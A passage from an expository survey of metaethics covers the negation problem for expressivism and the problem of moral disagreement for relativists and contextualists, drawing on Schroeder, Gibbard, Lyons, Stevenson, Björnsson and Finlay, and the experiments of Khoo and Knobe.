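1. Suppose "Dancing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act, *x*. To conflict with disapproval of dancing, *x* must be incompatible with dancing.
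2. Suppose "Not dancing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act, *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* must be incompatible with not dancing.
3. Then anyone who does *x* isn't dancing and anyone who does *y* is, so *x* and *y* are incompatible with each other.
4. So disapproving of *x* conflicts with disapproving of *y*, and nobody can consistently think that dancing is optional.

Expressivists have therefore usually said that "not wrong" expresses a different attitude, which Blackburn called tolerance. In this debate, "tolerance" only means whatever state of mind a person is in when she thinks an act is not wrong. This differs from the everyday sense, since people tolerate plenty of things they think are wrong. The definition doesn't explain why nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same act. Tolerating an act can't just be not disapproving of it, because then Ana would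 tolerate everything she has never thought about.

Schroeder compares the expressivist to a woman who believes that permissibility and impermissibility are two separate, unanalysable properties. She uses "not permissible" to mean "impermissible" and adds that nothing can have both properties. She is right about that, but her theory doesn't explain why, and it makes no use of the usual meaning of "not".

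### Same attitude or different attitudes

Schroeder distinguishes two ways states of mind might conflict. In what he calls A-type inconsistency, a person has the same attitude towards incompatible things, as when she believes that grass is green and believes that it isn't. In B-type inconsistency, she has two different attitudes towards the same thing, as when she disapproves of torture and tolerates it. Only some attitudes can produce A-type inconsistency. A person can wonder whether grass is green and wonder whether it isn't without being inconsistent. Schroeder calls belief and intention "inconsistency-transmitting" because having them towards inconsistent contents is itself inconsistent. He lets expressivists assume that some moral attitude has this property too. But he doesn't let them assume that disapproval and tolerance conflict, because he finds few good examples of conflict between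 different attitudes and thinks expressivists need to explain why these two conflict.

They would also have to keep making similar assumptions. "Torturing babies is wrong and stealing is wrong" does not express disapproval of doing both together, so it seems to need a further attitude. Its negation needs another, and so on for every longer sentence. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this consequence. They begin with two basic states, "is-commitment" and "ought-commitment", and say that each use of "not", "and" or "if" yields a new kind of state, which they define by the states it conflicts with and the inferences it supports. Schroeder objects that they have described what these states would have to do without showing that any states do it. Even someone willing to accept a few unexplained conflicts might not accept infinitely many.

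Schroeder makes the same complaint about Gibbard, whose model represents "not wrong" by whatever "wrong" excludes. The later version of the model has a further fault. In the tables of norms above, a system could permit an act without requiring it. But Gibbard's hyperplans always include a decision either to do a thing or not to do it, so no hyperplan leaves dancing optional. Dreier proposed in 2006 that people with complete plans can be indifferent, though never undecided. A diner who is still studying the menu is undecided between soup and salad, whereas one who has settled that either will do is indifferent. Allowing for indifference gives the following result:

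| Sentence | Plan to dance | Plan not to dance | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing is wrong | Excludes | Keeps | Excludes |
| Dancing is not wrong | Keeps | Excludes | Keeps |
| Not dancing is wrong | Keeps | Excludes | Excludes |

Without the last column, "Dancing is not wrong" and "Not dancing is wrong" would have the same content. Schroeder considers this the best of the earlier solutions, but it too assumes that different attitudes can conflict. Someone who thinks dancing is wrong has to disagree with the planner who is indifferent to it, so disapproval has to conflict with tolerance. Dreier himself worried that expressivists might have to explain the difference between indifference and indecision before they could use this solution.

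### Being for blaming

Schroeder found his own solution by asking why "Grass is green" doesn't have this problem. The sentence expresses a state of mind with two parts, the general attitude of belief and the property of being green. "Not" can go between them, since a person can believe that grass is *not* green. If the sentence instead expressed a single, unanalysable attitude towards grass, "believing-green", we would need a second attitude, "believing-not-green", for "Grass is not green", and we couldn't explain why the two conflict.

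Disapproval, he concluded, must also have two parts. The second part can't be the property of being wrong, because disapproval would then be a belief about a moral fact. Schroeder suggests that disapproving of an act is *being for* blaming people for it. Being for something is a very general positive attitude, and a person who is for doing something tends to do it, other things being equal. The four thoughts now come out like this:

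| What Ana thinks | In terms of being for |
|---|---|
| Ana thinks that torturing babies is wrong. | Ana is for blaming people for torturing babies. |
| Ana does not think that torturing babies is wrong. | Ana is not for blaming people for torturing babies. |
| Ana thinks that torturing babies is not wrong. | Ana is for not blaming people for torturing babies. |
| Ana thinks that not torturing babies is wrong. | Ana is for blaming people for not torturing babies. |

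On Schroeder's account, to disapprove of an act is to be for blaming people for it, and to tolerate an act is to be for not blaming people for it. These attitudes conflict because blaming and not blaming are incompatible. Schroeder uses blaming only as an example, and says that other things, such as avoiding the act, would work as well.

The same method gives rules for "and", "or" and "if". One premise of the earlier argument is that if torturing babies is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong. Someone who accepts this premise is for either not blaming people for torture or blaming them for paying for it. If she also thinks that torture is wrong, she is for blaming people for torture. If she then denies the conclusion that paying for it is wrong, she is for not blaming people for paying. Nobody could do everything she is for, so her attitudes are inconsistent and the argument is valid.

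All this assumes that being for incompatible things is inconsistent. Many positive attitudes aren't like that. A person can want to stay at home this evening and also want to go out without making a logical mistake. Being for something must therefore be more like intending it than wanting it.

In a review of *Being For*, the book in which Schroeder developed the theory, Mabrito (2009) raises a doubt about how it handles "or". Suppose Ana is sure that one of two acts is wrong but can't tell which. Under Schroeder's rule, she is for blaming people for one act or the other. That sounds like someone who doesn't care which act people blame each other for, whereas Ana does care and hasn't decided which.

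### What happens to "Grass is green"

The larger problem comes from factual sentences, which can contradict moral ones. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, Baker and Woods give the example of "Jack is not poor", which is inconsistent with "Everyone is either wicked or poor, but Jack is not wicked". If sentences can be inconsistent only by expressing the same attitude towards incompatible things, then "Jack is not poor" must express a state of being for something, as the moral sentence does. Beliefs must therefore be states of being for.

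Schroeder proposes that to believe something is to be for proceeding as if it is true, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. By his rule for "not", "Grass is not green" should then express being for *not proceeding* as if grass is green. But by his account of belief, believing that grass isn't green is being for *proceeding as if it isn't*. These attitudes differ, because someone who wants to leave the colour of grass an open question is for not proceeding as if it is green, but doesn't believe that it isn't green.

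To fix this, Schroeder has each sentence express a pair of states, a stronger one followed by a weaker one. "Grass is green" expresses:

1. being for proceeding as if grass is green;
2. being for not proceeding as if grass is not green.

Adding "not" to a sentence negates what the person is for in each of the two states, then swaps their order. For "grass is green", negating the weaker state gives being for *not* not proceeding as if grass is not green. The two negations cancel, leaving being for proceeding as if grass is not green. The swap puts this state first, as it should. In a moral sentence the two states are identical, so swapping them changes nothing.

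This works for "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some", but Schroeder argues that it fails for tenses, for words like "might" and for "most". For "might", a natural rule is that "Grass might be green" expresses only the weaker state, being for not proceeding as if grass isn't green. But a moral sentence has no weaker state. Incurvati and Schlöder emphasise in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* that, under this rule, "Murdering might be wrong" expresses the same thing as "Murdering is wrong". Schroeder had already noticed this and concluded that some part of the theory had to change.

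The repair also undermines a common reason for being an expressivist. Many expressivists start from the idea that beliefs only represent the world, while moral judgments move us to act and so must be more like desires. If belief is itself a desire-like state, that contrast is much harder to draw. Schroeder (2009), who is not an expressivist, calls the theory coherent and interesting in *Synopsis of Being For*, but "an extremely unpromising hypothesis about the language that we actually speak", though he thinks its problems are still worth working on. Hengst tries to avoid the pairs by treating moral and factual sentences alike as expressing dispositions with the same structure. On this view, "Murder is wrong" might express a disposition to be for blaming people for murder. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* agrees with Schroeder that expressivists need more structure, but argues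 that it should come from a quantifier, a word like "every" or "some".

### Can different attitudes clash?

Expressivists only have to pay this price if Schroeder is right to distrust clashes between different attitudes. Baker and Woods think such clashes are everywhere, and they offer several examples:

- A person who is 60% confident that it will rain should be 40% confident that it won't. If she is 50% confident that it won't, her levels of confidence conflict, although they concern the same two possibilities as before.
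- Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has conflicting preferences. The conflict can't simply come from incompatible contents, because even an ordinary preference, such as preferring rain to no rain, has those.
- Liking and disliking the same pair of shoes, all things considered, is inconsistent, and a pair of shoes has no negation.

A grandmother who dislikes dancing and also dislikes not dancing is curmudgeonly, but she isn't inconsistent. She would be inconsistent if she both liked and disliked dancing. Baker and Woods think approval and disapproval work the same way. If so, it isn't inconsistent to disapprove of both doing something and not doing it, but it is inconsistent to both approve and disapprove of doing it.

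They also deny that A-type inconsistency is any better understood. Saying that belief transmits inconsistency, while wondering doesn't, describes the difference without explaining it. The explanation may lie in what attitudes are for. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and two contradictory beliefs can't both fit it. Likes and dislikes guide choices, and liking and disliking the same thing in the same respect gives no guidance. Gibbard describes tolerance in similar terms in a passage quoted in *Disagreement and inconsistency* (Eriksson 2022). To tolerate an option is to treat it as eligible for picking, and to disapprove of it is to treat it as ineligible. This provides what Schroeder found missing, an account of tolerance that tells us more than that it conflicts with disapproval.

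According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Silk's "ordering expressivism" (2015) defines the meanings of moral sentences using weak preference, which is ranking one thing at least as high as another. As a rough illustration, "Dancing is wrong" might express ranking not dancing above dancing, and "Dancing is not wrong" might express ranking dancing at least as high as not dancing. No coherent ranking does both. A person who ranks the two equally thinks that dancing is optional, so the theory can distinguish "not wrong" from "required". It would still need to explain what makes a ranking a moral one, since people also rank things like tea and coffee without making moral judgments.

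None of this saves Horgan and Timmons's theory, because Baker and Woods agree that a theory can't rest on infinitely many unexplained conflicts. They ask for a small number of basic conflicts, with rules for building the rest. They must also explain why the conflict between "wrong" and "not wrong" is *logical* when the conflict between liking and disliking a pair of shoes is not. They answer that the difference lies in the words. "This is water" and "This is not H2O" can't both be true, but knowing that takes some chemistry. Understanding "not" is enough to know that "This is water" and "This is not water" can't both be true. Expressivists can likewise explain conflicts between sentences by whatever clashes of attitude they find, and call a conflict logical when it depends on words like "not".

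Eriksson accepts that different attitudes can clash but doubts that this explains why sentences are inconsistent. When his son says "I am an elephant" during a game, the boy expresses a fantasy, not a belief. The fantasy doesn't clash with anyone's belief, but the sentence still contradicts "You are not an elephant". An expressivist can answer that a sentence's meaning depends on the state it conventionally expresses, whatever a speaker does with it on a particular occasion. But conventions about sentences don't explain contradictions between thoughts. If Jack believes that grass is green and Julia supposes for the sake of argument that it isn't, they don't disagree, yet what he believes contradicts what she supposes.

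### Yes and no

Incurvati and Schlöder start from a conflict that anyone can observe in conversation. Someone who asks herself "Is murder legal?" and answers "Yes" expresses assent, and if she answers "No" she expresses dissent. She can't consistently give both answers. Incurvati and Schlöder take this clash as basic, and argue that every theory has to take some kind of inconsistency as basic. They explain "not" and "wrong" by what follows from using them. Two of their rules are enough to show how:

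- From assent to "not p", infer dissent from "p".
- From disapproval of an act, infer assent to "That act is wrong", and the other way round.

To "infer" an attitude, in their sense, is to be committed to it. Suppose Ana disapproves of torturing babies but assents to "Torturing babies is not wrong". Her disapproval commits her to assenting to "Torturing babies is wrong", while her assent to the negation commits her to dissenting from that same sentence.

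"Not" follows the same rule in "not wrong" as in "not legal". *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* makes this one of the conditions for an expressivist account, which should work whatever the negated sentence is about. The account must also distinguish thinking that an act isn't wrong from merely refusing to say that it is. Incurvati and Schlöder illustrate mere refusal with an election. Alice says that X or Y will win, and Bob answers "No! X or Y or Z will win." Bob dissents from what Alice said, but he doesn't believe that X and Y will both lose. If Z dropped out, he could agree with her without changing his mind about anything. A person who thinks that an act is not wrong has a more stable kind of dissent, which she can't give up without changing her mind. This distinction allows Incurvati and Schlöder to separate "is not wrong" from "might not be wrong". They can also separate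 "might be wrong" from "is wrong", which Schroeder could not do.

Of the rival theories, this one handles the most kinds of sentence with the fewest drawbacks. Its defenders still have to explain what it means to assent to the proposition that torturing babies is wrong. If it means believing the proposition, the theory starts to look like a form of realism on which moral beliefs commit people to attitudes. Incurvati and Schlöder can reply that "wrong" gets its meaning from its link with disapproval, so there is no moral property for the belief to be about. But a realist could accept their rules for "not" without accepting that reply.

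### The relativist's shorter answer

Relativists don't need any of this. By their basic rule, exactly one of the two sentences about torture is true relative to any given code, depending on whether that code forbids torture. The sentences contradict each other just as "Murder is legal" and "Murder is not legal" do under a single legal system.

Unwin's sentences are not a problem for relativism either. Ana may believe that the code forbids torturing babies, lack that belief, believe that the code does *not* forbid it, or believe that the code forbids *not* torturing them. These are four different conditions, and belief is the only attitude involved. "Grass is green" can still express an ordinary belief.

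Relativists haven't explained why it is a fault to believe contradictory things but not to suppose them. Realists and expressivists haven't settled that question either, so this doesn't count against relativism in particular.

The relativist's rule contrasts forbidding an act with not forbidding it, but a culture can also actively permit an act. Suppose the people of culture B accept one norm that forbids hurting babies and another that permits the rite, which hurts them. By the rule, the rite is wrong because a norm in the code forbids it, but Ben could fairly object that the code also permits it. The relativist must then say which norm prevails, or why a code can't contain both. If a code consists of people's attitudes, explaining why it can't contain both norms is very close to explaining why people can't both disapprove of an act and tolerate it.

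Prinz's version of relativism has a similar difficulty with "right" and "wrong". If a person has sentiments of both approval and disapproval towards the same act, the act is both right and wrong relative to her. Logic alone doesn't rule this out, because "right" isn't the negation of "wrong". Incurvati and Schlöder add a separate principle that nothing is both right and wrong.

The relativist's explanation also depends on keeping to one code, and Ana and Ben don't share one.

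## What Ana and Ben disagree about

Ana says "The rite is wrong" and Ben says "The rite is not wrong." Most people who overheard them would say that they disagree. The American philosopher David Lyons argued in 1976 that relativists, who want to count both of them right, have trouble agreeing with this. He posed a dilemma:

- Suppose both sentences are true without qualification. Then the rite is wrong and the rite is not wrong, and relativism is contradictory.
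- Suppose instead that each sentence is true only relative to a code. Then Ana has said that culture A's code forbids the rite, and Ben has said that culture B's code doesn't. Each could accept what the other said, so they have nothing to disagree about.

Moore had already used the second half of the dilemma in *Ethics* (1912). If a man who calls an act wrong is only stating that he has a certain feeling towards it, and another man who denies that it is wrong is only stating that he lacks the feeling, they never differ in opinion. Replacing their feelings with those of their societies doesn't help, because two men from different societies would then be talking about different societies. Suikkanen points out that on such a theory Ben could reply to Ana, "What you say is true, but the rite is not wrong," which would be a very strange thing to say.

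The problem arises even in familiar disputes, as when a conservative and a progressive argue about abortion with different ideas of what makes an act wrong (Björkholm 2025, *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*). It also affects agreement. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”*, Lyons observed that if two people from different groups both condemn an abortion, the relativist must say that they have made different claims, even though they think they agree.

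The first half of the dilemma is a problem for anyone who says only that a judgment is valid if it fits the norms of the person judging. If Ana and Ben both condemned the rite, the same judgment would be valid because it fits Ana's norms and invalid because it doesn't fit Ben's. The second half is a problem for contextualists, who hold that the speaker's code helps determine which claim a sentence expresses.

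Agent relativists avoid saying that the rite is both wrong and not wrong when only one group's code applies. If Ben's people perform the rite, only their code counts, so Ana and Ben contradict each other and Ana is mistaken. But people can belong to several groups, as Lyons noted. If the priest who performs the rite also belongs to a sect that forbids it, agent relativists must say that the rite is both wrong and not wrong.

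Lyons also considered a solution he found in Hare, that both judgments are justified because each follows from principles the person accepts after careful thought. This is consistent, but it doesn't amount to relativism, because two judgments can both be justified without both being true. For example, two forecasters with different evidence can both be justified when one predicts rain and the other doesn't, even though one of them will be wrong.

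### Motion and mass

Harman answers the charge of contradiction by comparing morality to motion. The rite can be wrong relative to one framework and not wrong relative to another, just as a cup on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. He also uses the example of mass, which physicists before Einstein took to be the same in every frame of reference.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, breaks this kind of relativism into three claims, using talk of reasons as the example. First, people used to believe that a consideration could simply be a reason for someone to do something. Second, a statement that something is a reason is true only if a longer relation holds, one that also includes a moral framework. Third, only the longer relation ever holds. On this view, people have found out that the truth of what they say depends on one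 more thing than they thought, but they haven't changed what they mean by their words.

This removes the contradiction but makes the other half of the dilemma more pressing, because Ana and Ben go on arguing even when they know all about each other's codes. Harman saw this gap, and in 1996 he suggested that relativists could speak in a "quasi-absolute" way, condemning an act to express their opposition to it without implying that theirs is the only correct framework. The analogy with motion therefore explains how Ana and Ben could both be right, but their disagreement has to come from their attitudes.

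### One claim, two verdicts

Truth relativists have a more direct reply, because they think a moral sentence expresses the same proposition whoever says it. Ana affirms that proposition and Ben denies it, so they aren't talking past each other. But the proposition is true relative to her code and false relative to his, so each has said something true by their own code. Kölbel calls such a disagreement "faultless", meaning that neither party has made a mistake. The most familiar examples are about taste. If one person says "Roller coasters are fun" and another says "No, they're not," they seem to disagree, though few people would insist that one of them is mistaken.

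However, if a proposition's truth can vary, one person can affirm it and another deny it without disagreeing. Dreier gives an example in which truth varies with time. Someone who denied in 1809 that the United States had a black President was not disagreeing with someone who affirmed it in 2009. A truth relativist has to explain why Ana and Ben, unlike these two people, disagree.

MacFarlane explains the disagreement by looking at how people assess each other's claims. We judge what the person in 1809 said by how things stood in 1809, and find that she was right, but Ana judges what Ben said by her own code, and finds that he was wrong. Whichever code an assessor uses, at most one of Ana's and Ben's claims is accurate, and MacFarlane thinks this is what makes it a disagreement.

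The explanation works, but it makes the disagreement look less faultless. Ana and Ben have each affirmed something false by the other's code, which is an ordinary way of making a mistake. No assessor who applies a single code finds that both are right. "Faultless" can only mean that each believes what is true by their own code. Ana can admit this about Ben and still think he is as wrong as a realist would think he is.

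The American philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon is less hopeful about such views. His *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism* (1994) considers a relativist who lets the two assertions contradict each other but credits each only with "local truth", or truth by the speaker's standards. The relativist then needn't endorse a contradiction, but Sturgeon thinks the proposal creates "enormous logical difficulties". One difficulty is that we normally infer what Ben said from "What Ben said is true". If "true" means "locally true", Ana has to reject that inference, and the relativist needs to say when it is allowed.

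### Disagreement in attitude

Expressivists don't need to find a claim that Ana affirms and Ben denies to explain why they clash. Ayer, however, thought at first that non-cognitivists couldn't explain moral disagreement at all. He accepted Moore's reasoning and gave an example in which one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice. Ayer concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value. He thought apparent moral arguments were about the facts of the case, with each side hoping that these would persuade the other. Since Ana and Ben already agree about the facts, they would have nothing left to dispute.

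Stevenson thought this concession was unnecessary. Suppose one friend says "Let's go to the cinema" and another says "I don't want to do that. Let's go to the symphony." They may agree about what is showing, what it costs and how much each of them likes music, but they still disagree, in an ordinary sense, about what to do. Stevenson later called this disagreement in attitude. It occurs when one person favours something that another opposes and, in his original account, neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged.

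On the expressivist account, Ana is against the rite and Ben isn't, and each would like the other to change attitude. They disagree even though they come from cultures with different moral codes and agree about every fact. Their disagreement can persist after all the evidence is in, as moral disagreements sometimes do, and it matters to both of them because it concerns what people will do to babies. Expressivists claim this explanation of moral disagreement as their main advantage over relativists.

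But people can have different attitudes without disagreeing, as Dreier argued in 2009. If Ana wants to live by the sea and Ben wants to live in the mountains, they aren't contradicting each other. Even when two people can't both get what they want, as when two runners each want to win the same race, they need not disagree about anything.

Stevenson's further condition excludes the runners, who may be happy for each other to want to win, but it seems too strict. Ana can disagree with a philosopher who died centuries ago and whose attitudes nobody can change, and Ben may not care what foreigners think of the rite. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, want an account that covers people who never talk to each other and people who disagree with their own earlier views, as Barack Obama came to do on gay marriage. They propose that two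 people disagree only if they accept things, such as beliefs or plans, that place incompatible demands on anyone who accepts them.

Gibbard's plans fit this description. Both runners can accept the same plan, which is to try to win whether you are in lane one or lane two. Ana and Ben can't share a plan. She plans not to take part if she is ever in Ben's position, with his upbringing and neighbours, and he plans to take part in that position. No one could adopt both plans. An opponent can still ask why Ana's plan for Ben's position should conflict with Ben's own, when only Ben will ever have to act in that position. Gibbard answers that people gain a great deal from thinking together about how to live, and can do so only if they treat each other's plans as rival answers to one question. This gives them a good reason to treat a difference in plans as a disagreement, though a realist will say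 that they disagree only if the question already has an answer.

### Can relativists borrow the clash?

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, argue that contextualists can use Stevenson's idea too. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to report Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Suppose this belief is that his own moral standard requires him to report Jim, and ours is that our standard doesn't. These beliefs are consistent, but they lead to a conflict over what to do, because people who subscribe to a moral standard generally prefer that everyone conform to it. Huck's belief and standard commit him to favouring the report, and ours commit us to opposing it.

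In conversation, a moral claim works much like a demand. Ana presses Ben to give up the rite, and he resists. Björnsson and Finlay call this a "quasi-expressivist" account. On this account, people convey the attitude by applying a standard that everyone takes them to support, whereas expressivism makes the attitude part of what the sentence means.

Lyons anticipated this kind of reply and objected that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. If Ana believes only that her group's norms forbid the rite, and Ben believes only that his group's norms don't, it is hard to see how these beliefs could support conflicting attitudes. Björnsson and Finlay can answer that the conflict comes from the standards people subscribe to, not from their beliefs about those standards. This is a good answer for a theory that uses the speaker's own standards, but a relativist who uses the culture's code has to assume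 that speakers support it. If Ana privately thought her people's code too strict, she could correctly say that the rite was wrong without opposing it, and her dispute with Ben would disappear.

Contextualists must also explain why Ana would say that Ben's claim is *false*, since what he said is true if he was talking about his own code. Björnsson and Finlay suggest that when people assess a moral claim, they often assess what the sentence would mean relative to the standard that matters to them. They write that considering whether Huck's standard really requires him to tell on Jim would be "a perverse fixation on truth for truth's sake".

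The case of the miners trapped in one of two shafts provides some support for this suggestion. The rescuer, who doesn't know which shaft they are in, says that she ought to block neither. A physicist then arrives with proof that they are in shaft A and tells her, "No, you ought to block A." The rescuer's remark may have been true relative to the evidence she had, but nobody is interested in that while there is still time to save all ten miners. Now suppose no physicist comes and she leaves both shafts open, so that one miner dies. At the inquiry, when everyone knows where the miners were, it would be natural to say that she was right. People are now judging her decision rather than trying to save the miners, so they use "right" relative to the evidence she had.

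Björnsson and Finlay explain a puzzle about knowledge in the same way. The philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out that "Huck believed that he ought to tell on Jim" sounds true but "Huck knew that he ought to tell on Jim" sounds false, even though Huck's belief may be both true and justified by his own standard. According to Björnsson and Finlay, when we say that Huck believed something, we describe his outlook, but when we say that he knew it, we also endorse it by our own standard. Someone retelling the novel without wanting to judge Huck could say that he knew he ought to tell but was too humane to do it.

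Not all critics have accepted this. *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014) argues that Björnsson and Finlay can explain how advice works but not how people assess each other's claims as true or false. Finlay later found a difficulty himself. In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, he describes two people deciding where to eat. One says, "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner." The other, who wants Thai food, can't reply "That's false." But if people could call a sentence false because it would be false if they said it themselves, this reply should be fine. Finlay no longer thinks the original explanation is enough by itself. He adds that speakers are mostly unaware that moral words are relative, whereas everyone knows that what "I" refers to changes with the speaker. As evidence, he notes that the view that moral words are relative is controversial even among experts. He estimated that fewer than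 5% of respondents to an informal poll at a 2016 workshop had any sympathy for it.

Expressivists can more easily explain how the restaurant case differs from the moral one. "I prefer Mexican" reports a preference, so replying "That's false" denies that the speaker has it. "The rite is wrong" expresses an attitude without reporting it. On the minimalist view of truth, Ben can say "That's false" simply to deny that sentence, which means the same when he uses it as when Ana does. Contextualists can explain the clash as well as expressivists can, but they have to add a theory about why people describe it as they do.

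### Arguing about the word

Plunkett and Sundell look for the disagreement in how people use words. They first note that people can disagree even when everything they literally say is true. Suppose one person says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and another answers "No, there are two." On a common analysis, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers disagree because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

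People also convey how they think a word should apply. At a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is, a guest asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone answers, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." The guest learns nothing new about Feynman's height, but learns something about the local use of "tall". There is probably a fact about local usage to learn in that case, but not in every case. Oscar and Callie are cooking, and both have just tasted the chili. He says it's spicy, and she says it's not spicy at all. They may agree about exactly how it tastes. They are settling where to set the threshold for "spicy", and they care about this because cooks don't usually add more spice to a dish they have agreed to call spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute over how to use a word in which the speakers use the word instead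 of talking about it.

"Wrong" suits such a dispute even better than "spicy" because people who agree to call an act wrong tend to go on to blame those who do it, punish them and teach their children to avoid it. Ana and Ben might each be saying something true by their own code while pressing for a use of "wrong" that would decide how everyone treats the rite. Plunkett and Sundell argue that since many disputes plainly work this way, we can't infer that two speakers mean the same thing by "wrong" just because they disagree. They don't claim that every moral dispute works this way.

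Finlay accepts that people negotiate over moral words but doubts that this is what they mean by moral disagreement. Ana objects to what happens to the babies, and how Ben talks about it seems a side issue. People can also have one kind of dispute without the other. Ana might condemn the rite to her sister while Ben defends it to his brother, without either having a view about how the other family should talk. Or suppose Carla's code forbids the rite only because it offends the gods. Carla and Ana agree that the rite is wrong, but they would disagree about which standard should govern the word "wrong".

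Defenders of the account can say that the dispute is about which moral standard to accept, and people can disagree about that without ever meeting. But then the dispute is no longer about language in particular, and Carla's case is still a problem for the account. Finlay concludes that relativists do better to say that Ana and Carla both oppose the rite and Ben doesn't.

### Perhaps they don't disagree

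Some relativists accept the second half of Lyons's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carol Rovane holds that people may live in different moral "worlds", whose truths have no logical relations to one another. Nobody can live by the truths of both worlds, but people in different worlds don't strictly disagree. David Velleman reaches a similar conclusion by claiming that communities divide conduct into different types of action. If Ben's people have no concept of torture that covers the rite, and Ana has no concept of the rite that matches theirs, then Ana and Ben have no common action to disagree about. Velleman's argument is less persuasive in a case like ours, because both can describe what happens to the baby.

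These philosophers need to explain why Ana and Ben seem to disagree. Perhaps people assume, often wrongly, that they share a standard with whoever they are talking to. Björnsson and Finlay note that people could reasonably keep assuming this, despite how common and hard to settle moral disputes are, if the basic standards of morality were very abstract and difficult to apply, as Kant and the utilitarians thought. People who shared such standards would still often disagree about particular cases. Björnsson and Finlay add that the appearance of contradiction seems to weaken as the standards become more obviously different. It is strong with Huck, a nineteenth-century American, and arguably weaker with a New Guinean headhunter who has had no contact with outsiders.

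Dogramaci, a realist, also doubts that very distant communities disagree, and asks whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs really disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice. He welcomes this doubt for a reason unrelated to relativism. If many communities disagree and we have no special evidence that ours is better placed, we seem no more likely to be right than a lottery ticket is to win. If the others are using different concepts, their beliefs don't compete with ours, and ours may be simply true. But he is talking about conflicts between beliefs, and grants that people can also disagree over what to do.

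### When do two communities share a moral word?

Philosophers have long tested theories of moral meaning by imagining a meeting between communities. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare imagines a missionary who visits an island of cannibals. Plunkett and Sundell discuss this scenario but disown its stereotypes. The islanders have a word that they use to commend people, as English speakers use "good". They apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average, while the missionary applies "good" to people who are meek and gentle. When the missionary learns their language and uses their word to describe a meek man, the islanders find his choice odd but understand that he is commending the man.

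Hare used the case to argue against theories on which a word's meaning is the standards for applying it. On such a theory, the missionary's word "good" would mean something like "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". The missionary and the islanders would then not be disagreeing, and a careful translator would not translate the islanders' word as "good". Hare thought both consequences were absurd. People use both words to commend things, so he concluded that commending is the main part of their meaning.

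The case is a problem for a relativist who simply equates "good" with whatever the speaker's group admires. It is less of a problem for a contextualist, who can say that both communities use the word by the same rule, so the translator is right to use "good". But people can use a word by the same rule without disagreeing, as when Inma says "I live in Paris" and Tarek says "I don't." The contextualist therefore still needs one of the explanations above to account for the disagreement.

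Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a similar case, Moral Twin Earth, in the early 1990s. They used it to challenge a form of realism that Richard Boyd defends, on which a moral word stands for whichever natural property causally regulates people's use of it. Moral Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that a different natural property regulates its people's use of "good" and "right". Our use might depend on the consequences of actions, for example, and theirs on whether people keep to certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the two planets' words stand for different properties, so when we say that an act is right and they say it isn't, both claims can be true.

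Horgan and Timmons modelled the case on an older one about water, in which the clear liquid in the lakes of Twin Earth is some substance other than H2O. Visitors who found this out would conclude that the locals' word "water" means something different from ours, and there would be nothing to argue about. By contrast, Horgan and Timmons say that visitors who found out what regulates the locals' use of "right" would still translate it as "right" and argue about which acts are right.

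An expressivist predicts this, because both planets use the word to express the same kind of attitude. A truth relativist can predict it too, since both planets would be assessing one proposition by different codes. Dogramaci reports no firm intuition that the planets disagree. He also sees a benefit in the result that Horgan and Timmons count against Boyd. But even if he is right about beliefs, the people of the two planets would still have to decide what to do when they met, and they would argue about it using the word we translate as "right". If the locals used the word only to sort acts, and never to praise or guide anyone, we would have much less reason to translate it that way.

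### Must one of them be mistaken?

These arguments rely heavily on what philosophers find it natural to say. Many philosophers reason that if one speaker says an act is wrong and another says it isn't, they disagree, so at least one of them must have said something false. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe called this "the exclusion inference" and ran three online experiments to test whether ordinary speakers make it.

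In the basic story, a man named Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by randomly stabbing a passerby. Sam tells a classmate that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In some versions, two members of an Amazonian tribe replace Sam and the classmate, and in others two extraterrestrials do. Each participant read one version and rated one statement on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). Some rated the statement that at least one of the judgments must be incorrect. The others rated a statement about disagreement. In the first and third experiments, this statement was that it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In the second, it was that the two speakers disagree.

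The third experiment also included a story with no moral content, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. The average ratings were as follows:

| Experiment | Jim's opponent | One must be incorrect | "No" is appropriate, or they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (248 people) | Same culture | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1 | Extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 |
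| 2 (521 people) | Same culture | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 2 | Extraterrestrial | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 (299 people) | Extraterrestrial, on Dylan | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, on Napoleon | 5.2 | 5.6 |

As the other speaker became more distant, ratings for "one must be incorrect" fell, but ratings for disagreement stayed high. In the first experiment the gap was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrials, but in the larger second experiment it was significant for all three pairs of speakers. There was no significant gap for Napoleon's helicopter. Khoo and Knobe conclude that people regard some moral disputes as real disagreements in which neither side has to be mistaken.

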